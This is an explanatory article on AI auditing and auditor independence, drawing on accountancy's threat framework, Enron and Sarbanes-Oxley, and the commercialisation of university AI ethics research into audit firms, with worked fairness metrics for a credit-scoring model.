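# The commercialisation of AI ethics research and the independence of AI auditing

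## What an AI audit is and what makes an auditor independent

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Companies commission audits to satisfy a regulator or a customer, or to find faults before somebody else does. Some auditors began as university researchers in AI ethics and have since founded companies, taken consultancy contracts or joined bodies that test AI systems for the firms that build or use them. This commercialisation of AI ethics research has set off a dispute over whether outsiders can trust an auditor who depends on the audited company for money or access. Accountants had the same dispute long before, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

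### Audit, assurance and evaluation

A bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a software vendor and lend to anyone whose application scores above a cut-off. A tester could run ten thousand old applications through the model and find that 30% of the women and 40% of the men clear the cut-off. This test is an evaluation because it measures what the model does without judging whether the result is good enough.

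Someone has to decide what result counts as failing an audit. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, describes a common test from American employment practice, which checks whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. For the bank, the ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75, so the auditor reports that the model fails. Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, wants evaluators to set such thresholds before they run the test, because an evaluator who picks one afterwards could explain away an unwelcome result.

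An audit can also cover much more than numbers. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, proposed a list of questions for auditors. For the bank, these would include whether the model suits the loans it actually scores, where the training data came from, and whether someone with real authority who didn't help build the model reviews how it runs.

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes it as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness" of AI systems, and counts developers, users and outside specialists among those who do it. Audits are one part of assurance, as are certificates and routine testing.

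People use these words interchangeably, as Bogen complains, and the confusion can make a piece of work look like more than it is. METR, a research organisation that has run evaluations with leading AI developers, said in 2024 that these evaluations should not be mistaken for meaningful oversight.

Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. These take different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both. He also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. If an auditor publishes the 30% and the 40%, readers can dispute its conclusion. If it writes only that the model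 looks fair, on the basis of confidential data, they have to take its word, so it matters a great deal who the auditor is.

### First, second and third parties

When a bank is buying a credit model, an audit by the vendor's staff is first-party and an audit by the bank's own staff is second-party. A third-party auditor belongs to neither organisation, regardless of who pays for the audit.

Bogen describes a different usage, in which a reviewer under contract to the auditee (the company whose system is under audit) is a second party, and only a more independent reviewer is a third party. An outside firm that the auditee hires is therefore a third party to some writers and a second party to others, so people can agree on all the facts about an audit and still disagree about whether it was a third-party audit. The definition above is useful because it separates the auditor's affiliation from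 the source of its funding.

First-party checks have a good deal going for them. Insiders can see the code, the data and the colleagues who will speak frankly. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, and warned that pressure to publish them could make companies look less hard at themselves. But it also expected companies to go easier on their own work than an outsider would. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because the results rarely leave the building. (Their own definition of an audit includes the word "independent", which sits awkwardly with the internal audits they go on to describe.)

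Bogen treats independence as a spectrum, and looks at who decides which systems and questions are in scope, whether the findings are made public, and whether the auditor hopes for a lasting relationship with the company or others like it. A third-party auditor can do badly on all three, so the party labels are a limited guide to independence.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The international board that writes the accountants' code of ethics (IESBA, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is the state of mind that lets an auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

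The code relies heavily on that imaginary third party, who need not be an accountant but knows enough to weigh the matter impartially, and who takes into account everything the auditor knew or could reasonably have known. This makes the test stricter than asking how something would look in a newspaper, but also more lenient in some ways, because a tie that sounds bad in a headline may seem trivial to someone who has all the facts.

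The appearance of independence matters even when an auditor is honest, because nobody else can inspect the auditor's mind. A woman who audits a bank's credit model while her husband runs the vendor's sales team may be scrupulous, but the bank's borrowers would have no way to tell. Conversely, an auditor with no visible ties may badly want a job at the vendor. Rules can deal with family ties much more effectively than with private ambitions.

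IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats, which apply to AI auditors with hardly any translation.

| Threat | What can go wrong | In the credit-scoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement | The auditor earns a third of its income from the vendor |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on earlier work by its own people without judging it properly | The auditor's consulting arm designed the fairness test whose results the auditor now accepts |
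| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position until objectivity gives way | The audit firm's founder tells legislators that the vendor's model is fairer than any loan officer, then audits it |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | The lead auditor and the vendor's chief scientist spent six years in the same laboratory |
| Intimidation | Pressure, actual or perceived, deters the auditor from acting objectively | The vendor hints that it will cut off access to the model if the auditor asks for another month of tests |

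One circumstance can create several threats, and under the code, accountants should weigh their combined effect. If the combined threat is too high, they can remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives review by a second, impartial professional as a common safeguard. No safeguard is enough for some ties, such as a financial interest in an audit client, which the standards forbid auditors to hold.

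The guide's example of intimidation is a chief executive who threatens to fire the audit firm if it takes extra time over some overseas transactions. AI companies can also threaten to withdraw access, and an auditor who loses access to an unreleased model may have nothing left to audit. Evaluators who work inside the companies are especially vulnerable to this pressure. A reader replying to Buck cited Enron as a precedent and compared the position to having a sibling who tells you everything until you report something serious to your parents, so you must give up either the access or your integrity. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying, but thought Redwood could survive losing its official ties to developers.

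### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest publicly traded corporation in the United States by 2001. Its bankruptcy filing on 2 December that year was the largest by an American corporation up to then. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also its consultant. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* reports that a Senate subcommittee examined the records and found that Enron had moved at least $27 billion, almost half its assets, off its books and into related entities. Enron's board knew about Andersen's two roles and approved of them, although they left the firm auditing its own work, which accountants call self-review, and with substantial consulting fees to protect, which they call self-interest.

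Andersen, Enron's auditor, told the company's directors that Enron was using high-risk accounting and doing extensive business off the books. The directors let both continue, and shareholders, who did not learn the extent of it, lost virtually their entire investment. The episode is strong evidence that Andersen had a conflict of interest and that its audit failed the people who relied on it. It is weaker evidence that Andersen's consulting fees caused the failure, because no one can know how the audit would have gone without them.

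Andersen did not survive either. It was convicted in 2002 over its handling of the Enron audit and gave up its licences, and some 28,000 employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but this did not revive the business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, went after the ties one at a time:

- An audit firm may not sell a listed company any of eight kinds of other service while auditing it. They include bookkeeping, valuation, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audit. A new oversight board can add to the list.
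- The company's audit committee, drawn from its own board of directors, must approve the audit and any other permitted service in advance, with an exception for small amounts. The company must disclose to investors that the committee approved the non-audit work.
- The partner who leads the audit, and the partner who reviews it, must step aside after five years in a row. The limit had been seven, according to EY (2017), itself one of the big audit firms.
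- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or other senior accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

Of the five threats, the ban on other services mainly addresses self-review and self-interest, and the last two rules mainly address familiarity. The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, ending more than a hundred years in which the profession had regulated itself. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory levy in proportion to their market value.

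Congress required audit partners to rotate but only ordered a study of whether audit firms should too. The levy funds the overseer, but each company still pays its own auditor.

### Who pays the auditor

Six sources could fund an audit of the bank's credit model, and each leaves the auditor dependent on someone.

The vendor can pay for the audit, as in accountancy, but the auditor then depends on the vendor for the next contract. Bogen points out that the hope of future work, from this client or from others watching, could soften findings even when the auditor has full editorial control. A contingent fee, which varies with the audit's conclusion, would tie the auditor's pay directly to its findings.

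The terms of an audit matter as much as who pays for it, as Bogen shows by comparing two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the audit firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. The report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced its wording. A rival, pymetrics, paid academic researchers through a grant to their university before they delivered any results. The researchers published the contract and the budget, and pymetrics had no right to edit or withhold their findings, apart from proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to the apparent conflict of interest.

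The bank can pay the auditor instead. The auditor then no longer needs to please the vendor to get paid, but it depends on a customer that may already have spent heavily on the model and would like to hear that it chose well. It also still needs the vendor to give it access to the model.

A charitable foundation can pay for the audit, but the auditor then depends on the next grant and on whatever the trustees care about that year. If the foundation's wealth comes from technology shares, the auditor still has some indirect financial dependence on the industry it audits.

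If the state pays for an audit, the auditor depends on a budget that politicians control and on a government that may want the technology to succeed. Public funding does not resolve questions about access either. When the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, arranged to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, it withheld the details of the agreements, citing "commercial sensitivities". Bogen therefore rates the arrangement as only moderately independent.

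Companies can also pay into a pooled fund that somebody else spends, which shifts the dependence to whoever runs the fund.

Some audits are not commissioned by anyone. A journalist or an academic tests a bank's lending from outside, often without the bank's knowledge, and publishes whatever they find. Their salary usually comes from a newspaper, a university or an advocacy group, each of which has interests of its own. These outsiders have the most freedom of any auditor but the least access. They can usually test only what the public can reach, after release, and a model that passes every statistical test of its outputs may still rely on a stereotype that is visible only in its internal workings.

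There are four main views on what to do about this. Defenders of paid assurance hold that auditors can do honest and useful work for clients who pay them, as auditors in other industries do. Critics of industry money think the damage starts before anyone commissions an audit, with AI ethics research that favours its funders. Others want to make AI auditing a regulated profession, with qualifications, standards and penalties for bad work. The most demanding view is that none of this will be enough unless someone other than the auditee chooses and pays the auditor.

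## How university ethics groups came to sell audits

Between 2016 and 2019, governments, companies and expert panels published many documents on how to build ethical AI. According to *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), most of them came down to the same five principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, be just, and be able to explain what the system does. Few people objected to these principles, but they were too general for a bank to use in deciding whether its credit model was acceptable. "Justice", for example, could mean giving men and women the same opportunity to qualify for a loan or approving them at the same rate.

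The vagueness also suited companies that wanted to look good. Floridi and colleagues describe "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes unsupported claims about how ethical its systems are.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from a charity, the Leverhulme Trust. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* recounts that by 2019 the centre's philosophers were arguing that AI ethics had to go beyond announcing principles and find ways to handle conflicts between them. An audit requires someone to handle these conflicts, if only roughly, so researchers who could turn a principle into a test had something companies might pay for.

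### Holistic AI and the move from ethics to auditing

Emre Kazim, a philosopher, joined the computer science department at University College London (UCL) in 2018. He told Behrens in the interview *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* that people were then talking about scandals involving Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in politics, American algorithms that predicted who would reoffend, and a CV-sorting tool that Amazon retired because it was biased against women. Engineers in the department wanted to show the public which algorithms deserved trust, but there was little evidence on how to assess them.

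Kazim teamed up with Adriano Koshiyama, a doctoral student who worked on technical tests. Koshiyama and his co-authors wrote an auditing framework, the team piloted it, and the two then spun out a company, Holistic AI, in 2020. Kazim didn't leave UCL altogether at first. *Emre Kazim*, an undated biography from the International Curators Forum, lists him as both co-founder of the company and a research fellow at the university.

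The company tests for bias, explainability, robustness and privacy, and looks at how the client governs the system. It chooses tests to fit the use, so it tests a hiring system for bias but not a trading algorithm.

Kazim told Behrens that the founders stopped using the phrase "AI ethics" because everyone has their own ethical outlook and the word provokes arguments. "Auditing is a process that the industry knows and understands," he said. The change also made commercial sense, because a client can buy an audit without admitting to an ethical problem. But an auditor who measures bias, explainability, robustness and privacy has little occasion to say that a system shouldn't exist. Kazim thought ethics boards might still be useful for cases that are legal but morally dubious.

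Kazim also said that when an audit goes badly, the company proposes fixes and declares the system assured once the client has made them. He compared this to a medical diagnosis. Accountants would see a self-review threat, because the firm judges repairs that it recommended. The arrangement probably produces better systems, since a client who hears only "fail" may not know what to do next, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the final verdict.

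Holistic AI is now based in California, with its two founders as joint chief executives. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists products well beyond audits, including software that finds AI tools staff use without their employer's knowledge, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. The company claims Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users. It has also audited Wikipedia under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Silicon Canals' *Holistic AI Completes World-First Independent Audit of Wikipedia* reported.

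### BABL AI

Shea Brown, the founder of an audit company, came from astrophysics at the University of Iowa. *The algorithm audit*, which Brown wrote with two colleagues there, Davidovic and Hasan, proposed a method with three parts. The auditor lists the interests of everyone the algorithm affects, measures the features that matter ethically, and draws up a matrix showing which measurements bear on which interests. With the bank's credit model, an applicant's interest in equal treatment would connect to the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and her interest in privacy to what the bank does with her data.

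Brown founded BABL AI and became its chief executive while he was on Iowa's physics and astronomy faculty, according to *Shea Brown*, a profile by ForHumanity, which made him a fellow. BABL AI's *The BABL Way* (2023) lists Jovana Davidovic, one of his co-authors, as the company's chief ethics officer.

BABL AI sells audits, consulting and courses. The laws its audits cover include the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and its courses include a certificate for AI auditors. The company's *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown* describes a training programme, introduced in February 2026, that is based on the methods the company uses in its own audits. Some of the people who buy this training may become its competitors.

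Companies often buy audits because regulators or large customers ask for them. Brown (2026) writes that compliance and procurement increasingly require bias audits of hiring tools. In 2018, by contrast, companies that bought ethical advice were mostly responding to bad publicity or to their own conscience.

Arthur Andersen got into trouble at Enron for selling consulting to a company it also audited. Offering both services creates that kind of problem only if the same client buys both, and a catalogue of services doesn't show whether any client does.

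### Start-ups with looser university ties

The consultancy Ethical Intelligence grew out of a student society that Olivia Gambelin co-founded at the University of Edinburgh in 2018, whose members met weekly in a pub to talk about AI ethics. She told Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*, that commercial interest soon followed, and that she saw a large demand and a large supply with "nobody in the middle". She and Anna van Oosterzee, another master's student, launched the consultancy in August 2019, after testing its methods with a group of students on three client projects that summer.

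The firm sold advice from a team of 15 specialists, in the form of risk analyses, protocols and project proposals. Its early clients included the Scottish Government and the investment firm Franklin Templeton. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy* shows how many ties a university can have to a company it didn't found. Edinburgh gave the firm office space, introduced it to lawyers and accountants, and put the founders through a 12-week programme that came with £3,000. One of its philosophers, Mark Sprevak, joined the board. The university also hired the firm for a project on technology to support students who may be vulnerable to mental health difficulties.

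Ethical Intelligence was still not a spin-out in the strict sense. The UK government's *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies* (DSIT, 2023) reserves the term for companies built on intellectual property from a university's research, whereas Ethical Intelligence began with two graduates, their idea and a free office.

EthicAI, formed in 2022, is harder to classify. The company says in its press release *Cambridge spinout launches new tool to boost confidence in AI* (2025) that it spun out of the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge and that its whole founding team had done AI ethics research at the university. The release doesn't claim that Cambridge licensed anything to EthicAI or owns part of it, and former researchers can found a company without taking any of the university's intellectual property with them. The word "spinout" lends the company some of Cambridge's reputation whether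 or not such a formal tie exists, so a buyer who cares about the connection would do well to ask what it consists of.

Tanya Goodin is EthicAI's founder and chief executive, and members of the founding team previously worked at organisations including the BBC, Barclays and UBS. In June 2025 EthicAI launched BeehAIve, a cloud service that organisations can use to check their AI systems. It scores models and data on 15 ethical dimensions, compares them with laws such as the EU AI Act, and recommends how to fill the gaps. Such software lets a small firm serve many more customers than its staff could visit.

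LMArena also grew from a university project into a company, though it did not come out of ethics research. Students at the University of California, Berkeley started it. Visitors to its website put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are combined into a public ranking. Models do not pass or fail, but a high place in the ranking is good advertising, so developers have a strong interest in how LMArena counts the votes. LMArena also has an interest in keeping developers happy, because its customers include developers of the models it ranks.

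### Methods that stay in the university

Researchers can put an audit method into use without founding a company. In March 2022, six researchers from Oxford and Bologna published capAI as a free download. The European Union was then debating its AI Act, and companies could see that they would soon have to show that "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, met the new rules. *Professor Matthias Holweg develops AI ethics and compliance toolkit*, from Christ Church, the Oxford college where Holweg is a fellow, describes a procedure based on a database of past AI failures. Holweg hoped that it would become a standard process for all AI systems.

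A company that uses capAI first reviews each stage of a system's life internally, from design to retirement. It then fills in a summary for the EU's public database. It can also produce a scorecard for customers that covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

Floridi and colleagues call the result an "independent" assessment, which is an overstatement because the company's own staff can carry out the whole review. The internal review is meant to be confidential, although the company may have to produce it in a legal dispute. The scorecard is optional in one passage, but in another the company "should" give it to all its counterparties. A company could therefore follow the procedure, find serious faults, and show the public only the summary that the law would require.

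The researchers hold the copyright themselves. They also disclose that Luciano Floridi sat on the expert group whose principles fed into the proposed Act and that Mariarosaria Taddeo chaired the board of Noovle, an Italian company. Neither role means that the procedure is bad, and the disclosure lets readers judge.

Public money can also pay for a free tool. A project led from Glasgow, with more than 30 researchers at seven British universities, received £3.5 million from Responsible AI UK, a research funding programme. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* explains that the tool brings people affected by an AI system's decisions into the audit. A paying client might never think to invite them.

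The Institute for Experiential AI at Northeastern University in Boston sells advice to companies. Clients hire the institute, so nobody has to set up a new firm or divide its shares. This in-house consultancy spares the academics a good deal of risk, but it puts the university's name on the advice and gives the university an interest in keeping the client.

Sponsored studies are narrower. A company funds a single piece of research or gives academics access to carry it out, and the academics then return to their other work. Examples include the audit of pymetrics by Northeastern researchers and a study of ethics auditing at the drug company AstraZeneca.

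### Fairwork's change from public ratings to paid certificates

Fairwork was a research project for several years before it offered anything for sale. The Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center set it up in 2018 to rate how digital platforms, such as delivery apps, treat their workers. Its national teams interview workers, invite the platforms to respond, and publish the scores in a league table. They have done this in 41 countries.

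In April 2026 it became a company, and Oxford University Innovation's *Explore our portfolio* lists it among the university's ventures. It now certifies firms that commission the human labour behind AI, such as data labelling and content moderation. It checks whether the workers earn a living wage, have secure contracts and can complain without losing their jobs. It doesn't test the AI models themselves.

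Its executive director, Mark Graham, is a professor at Oxford, and another director, Richard Heeks, is a professor at Manchester. The company is a non-profit limited by guarantee, a British legal form with members instead of shareholders. Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* concludes from this that it has "no commercial stake in the outcome of any certification". Its directors will not get rich from lenient verdicts, but a non-profit still has to pay salaries. If fees fund those salaries, disappointing a series of clients could hurt it much as it would hurt any other auditor.

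The old ratings could place a badly run platform at the bottom of a public table. Clients of the new scheme choose between a one-off audit and full certification, and Fairwork promises in its *Certification FAQs* that audit reports stay confidential unless the client decides to publish them. Prices depend on the client's suppliers and the amount of work involved.

Fairwork has a serious argument for the change, which is that public ratings made conditions more visible but didn't oblige companies to change how they chose and managed their suppliers. A certified client must open a real project to inspection, allow anonymous interviews with workers, and agree to a plan with deadlines for fixing problems. Fairwork won't certify a firm that obstructs the interviews. Workers at a supplier may well gain more from this than from a bad score in a report. But the public learns less about the firms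 that fail, because a firm with a poor audit doesn't have to publish it.

### Who owns the method and who may publish

How a university group moves from research to paid work affects who controls the audit method and who can release the findings, which both matter to anyone who relies on the audit.

| Route | Who usually owns the method | Who may publish the results | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out | The university, which licenses it to the company | Whoever the contract between company and client names | Holistic AI |
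| In-house consultancy | The university | Whoever the contract between university and client names | Northeastern's institute |
| Sponsored study | The researchers or their university | The researchers, if the contract protects them | The pymetrics audit |
| Non-profit with fee income | The non-profit or its parent universities | The client, for a confidential audit | Fairwork |

Ownership matters less than the table might suggest. *Understanding UK AI R&D commercialisation and the role of standards* (2022), a study for DCMS, the government department then responsible for digital policy, found that software patents are hard to get in Britain. A list of audit questions would presumably be even harder to protect, especially after its inventors have published it in a journal. Any rival can read *The algorithm audit* and try the three steps on a client. An audit company mostly sells the labour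 of people who know how to apply the method, plus software and a name that customers recognise.

University researchers usually want to publish their findings because their careers depend on it, but clients who pay for private advice usually want the findings kept private. When a researcher becomes an adviser, the client's preference tends to win unless someone writes a right to publish into the contract, as the pymetrics researchers did.

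### Why universities encourage it

Britain grades its universities' research every few years through the Research Excellence Framework, and the grades help decide how much public money each university gets. Part of the grade is for "impact", meaning effects outside academia. This gives departments a reason to value ethicists whose work changes how companies behave.

In its submission for the Leverhulme Centre, for example, the University of Cambridge claims that the centre influenced several company policies. These include the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, two months after the centre hosted a workshop attended by Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. The university also quotes grateful statements from the AI company GoodAI and an engineer at Samsung about a competition that gave AI systems tests of animal intelligence. None of this is improper, but a university that will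 later want a company's testimonial has a mild reason to stay on good terms with it, even when no money changes hands.

DSIT recommended that the rules for the next exercise, in 2028, "strongly emphasise" spin-outs and other commercial work as a form of impact. Founding an audit company would then count more clearly in a department's favour than before.

The other obvious incentive is equity, a share in the ownership of the company. An academic who makes something with commercial potential reports it to the university's technology transfer office, and the two decide whether to license it to an existing company or start a new one based on it. If they start a new one, the university typically licenses its rights to the company in return for shares.

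How large a share it should take has been a sore point for years, and DSIT gathered a good deal of evidence on it, including a survey with 620 usable responses from founders:

- The average university stake had fallen from about 25% to about 18% in ten years, and many leading universities were doing most of their deals at 5–15%.
- Universities' first offers were much higher. Founders reported an average opening demand of 34%, and more than one in four said that the university had first asked for half the company or more.
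- Only 39% of founders thought that they had got a fair deal from the university, while 43% thought that they hadn't.
- The process took 11 months on average.

No complete list of British spin-outs existed, so the survey wasn't a random sample, and founders with a grievance may be over-represented. The review recommended stakes of 10% or less for companies that rely only on software, on the grounds that rivals can work around their intellectual property more easily and that universities usually give them less support. Most AI audit companies would fall into that group.

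Even a small stake in an audit company gives a university a financial interest in the company keeping its clients. Suppose a university owns 10% of an audit company worth £20 million, and losing one big client would cut the company's value by a quarter. If that client left because of an honest audit, the university would lose £500,000 on paper. The university probably wouldn't interfere, but if one of its ethics professors praised the company's methods, a reasonable outsider could still wonder whether the professor was impartial.

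Profit is a weak general explanation for why universities back these companies, though. British universities made £244 million from licences and £86 million from selling shares in 2021/22, together equal to 2.1% of their research spending. Six universities took about half of the licence income and about 60% of the income from shares. Most universities make no substantial profit from technology transfer, and some lose money. Oxford University Innovation's *Companies formed* reports that spin-outs send millions of pounds back into research at Oxford, but few universities have a portfolio like Oxford's.

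DSIT's review aimed to help spin-outs grow faster, and it treated conflicts of interest as one of several risks for universities to manage. It asked universities to have experienced individuals handle these matters, because committees that meet irregularly cause delay. That may be good advice for a spin-out that makes batteries, but when a spin-out sells independent judgement, having a committee question who owns what might justify the delay.

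Universities are also trying to keep their researchers. DCMS found that AI researchers were leaving for large technology companies, which offer higher pay and far more data and computing power. It also found that researchers who might have founded spin-outs often joined these companies instead. A university may keep some of them by letting staff run a business on the side.

Junior researchers face a more basic pressure, because research grants run for a few years and the jobs they fund end when the money does. One postdoctoral researcher in the Cambridge submission held her post from October 2017 to July 2020. DSIT heard that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were more likely than senior academics to leave and lead a spin-out. Holistic AI, founded by a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher, fits this pattern.

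Professors such as Graham at Fairwork can direct an audit body while holding a university chair. This affects their independence as auditors, because someone with a university salary can afford to lose a client, while a founder who gave up academic work for the company may not be able to.

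## How AI audits are carried out

Most AI audits follow roughly the same order as a financial audit. The auditor agrees a scope, picks criteria, gets access, runs tests, reaches a judgement, writes a report and sometimes returns later to see what has changed. The client can influence each step without being dishonest, because it knows its own systems better than the auditor and usually pays for the audit.

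Much of what outsiders know about early AI ethics auditing comes from *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), which is based on interviews with 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five had in-house auditors. More than half of the 23 were start-ups. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the EU's AI Act became law, so they may be a poor guide to how auditing works now.

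### Scope and criteria

An auditor hired by the vendor of a bank's credit model could test only the model's scores, or could also examine the decisions of loan officers who sometimes overrule them. If officers tend to overrule the model in favour of people they know, an audit of the scores alone will miss it. The vendor will probably propose the narrower audit, and can argue with some justification that the bank's officers are not its responsibility.

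Auditors told Schiff and colleagues that they negotiated the scope with clients, often throughout the audit, while hoping that the client would hire them again. Ten of the organisations in the study looked at how a company governs its AI, five looked at particular algorithms, four did both, and the other four sold software for testing. An audit could take a few weeks or more than a year. Emre Kazim of Holistic AI told Tech Monitor that his company's work varies in a similar way, from a presentation on good practice to a forensic inspection of data and algorithms. A customer who hears only that a product "has had an AI audit" can't tell what kind of audit it was.

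The scope of an audit also determines whom the auditor talks to. The auditors interviewed mostly dealt with data scientists, engineers, lawyers and risk managers, and only a few sought out members of the public. A client can prevent conversations with the public without forbidding them, by giving the auditor a list of employees and a deadline.

Next, the auditor needs something to measure the system against, such as a law, an industry standard or the company's own principles. The client has the most influence when it wrote the principles. The auditors said that they had no standard tests for common problems such as bias and that, even where a law applied, regulators had not explained what it required. Clients therefore had considerable room to shape the criteria. When an auditor found that a fairer model would be less accurate, the people who had requested the audit chose which version to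 use and where to set the threshold. Bogen advises setting the threshold before the tests, but this gives less protection if the client sets it.

### What different kinds of access can establish

The auditor decides how much access to ask for and whether to accept the job if the client grants less. The client may not be able to give much access. Several auditors in the interviews found that clients had no list of their models and did not know where the data came from.

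*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) ranks auditors' access to a system in seven levels. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the bank's credit model.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A question the auditor can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and answers from the developers, but no use of the model | Did the vendor plan any tests for bias? |
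| 2. Queries | The ability to submit invented applications and see the results | Does the score change if only the postcode changes? |
| 3. Inputs | The real applications that the vendor used to build the model | Does the model approve men and women at different rates? |
| 4. Outcomes | Records of which borrowers repaid | Among people who repaid, would the model have rejected more of the women? |
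| 5. Parameters | The ability to adjust the model's settings | Do small adjustments change many decisions? |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective that the vendor trained the model to meet | How much accuracy would it cost to narrow the gap? |
| 7. Full access | Everything, including the type of model and its design | Would another design have done better? |

An auditor with query-only access to a bank's model can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This is good evidence of how the model treats that pair, but little evidence of how it treats the bank's real applicants, because the auditor doesn't know who they are and has to trust that the model they are querying is the one the bank uses.

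An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for the cause of a gap by changing the settings, retraining the model with a different objective and checking whether the gap shrinks. But the internals don't show what the bank's staff do with a score.

Company documents can show who approved a model, what tests they had seen and whether anybody objected. Koshiyama and colleagues rank this kind of access, which they call process access, lowest because it reveals the least about the algorithm. But documents may be more useful than the model itself for establishing responsibility, since testing cannot reveal that a manager knew about a problem before approving the release. However, documents can also describe checks that nobody carried out.

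The level of access can determine which kind of fairness an auditor can test. An auditor who sees only a bank's loan applications can check for equality of outcome by comparing the approval rates of men and women. Equality of opportunity means that men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan, so testing for it requires knowing who repaid. A bank that withholds repayment records, perhaps for sound privacy reasons, in effect limits the auditor to testing equality of outcome.

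Koshiyama and colleagues recommend full access where the risks are medium to high, and give self-driving cars as a typical case. They also think full access suits internal auditors and in-house consultants best, because an outsider would need agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data. Together, these recommendations would leave the most dangerous systems to the least independent auditors. However, the obstacles they list are contractual, and companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements with outsiders.

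### The technical audit

Once the auditor has access, it decides which tests to run and on what data. The client usually supplies the data, so it can influence the result by choosing which years, branches or products the data cover.

*Towards algorithm auditing* is a guide to this stage. Holistic AI's two founders wrote it with 20 co-authors, whose employers included Cisco, the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, the UK tax authority and Unilever, which Holistic AI claims as one of its users. The guide predicts a new industry of algorithm auditing, in which Holistic AI was already competing. The tests come largely from published computer science, so anyone with the skill can check them.

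The method covers four kinds of risk, and follows each from the collection of data to the system's daily use.

- Robustness: The auditor measures the model's average error on data that the vendor did not use to build it. In a harsher test, the auditor looks for the small change to each application that would cause the largest error, and averages those worst cases.
- Bias: The auditor compares results across groups, or checks whether the model treats similar individuals alike.
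- Explainability: The auditor works out which pieces of information drive the decisions. In one illustration, a mortgage model had no information about applicants' sex, yet the applicant's income and the size of the loan counted for more when the applicant was a woman.
- Privacy: The auditor attacks the model as a thief would, for example by trying to discover whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

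For equality of opportunity, the guide uses a measure called the average odds difference:

average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR of group A − FPR of group B) + (TPR of group A − TPR of group B)]

In the bank's case, TPR (the true positive rate) is the model's approval rate among people who repaid, and FPR (the false positive rate) is its approval rate among people who defaulted. If the model would approve 60% of the women who repaid and 10% of the women who defaulted, compared with 75% and 20% of the men, then with women as group A, the difference is the average of −10 and −15, or −12.5 percentage points. A model that is fair by this measure would score close to zero, but it could still approve men and women at different overall rates if one group had repaid more often.

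No model can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them. Reducing one of the four kinds of risk can also increase another. Reducing bias can make a model less accurate, and making a model easier to explain can make it easier to copy. To illustrate the choice, Koshiyama and colleagues plot many versions of one model by bias and accuracy. They accept a bias score between −0.1 and 0.1 and an accuracy of at least 0.53, and only three versions qualify. Slightly different limits would have admitted other versions or none. The guide advises designers to set such limits by consulting the business and its users as well as standards and regulations. That is sensible for designing a product, but if an auditor then tests the product against those limits, the client has helped set the standard for its own audit.

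### The statistical bias audit

A statistical bias audit is much narrower, and often needs nothing more than a table of who applied and who succeeded. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is then:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

The most successful group therefore has a ratio of 1, and every other group has a ratio of 1 or less. A ratio below 0.80, like the credit model's 0.75, is a warning sign of discrimination under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. Many auditors use the rule even where the law doesn't require it. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* notes that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to obtain the ratios but sets no threshold for fairness.

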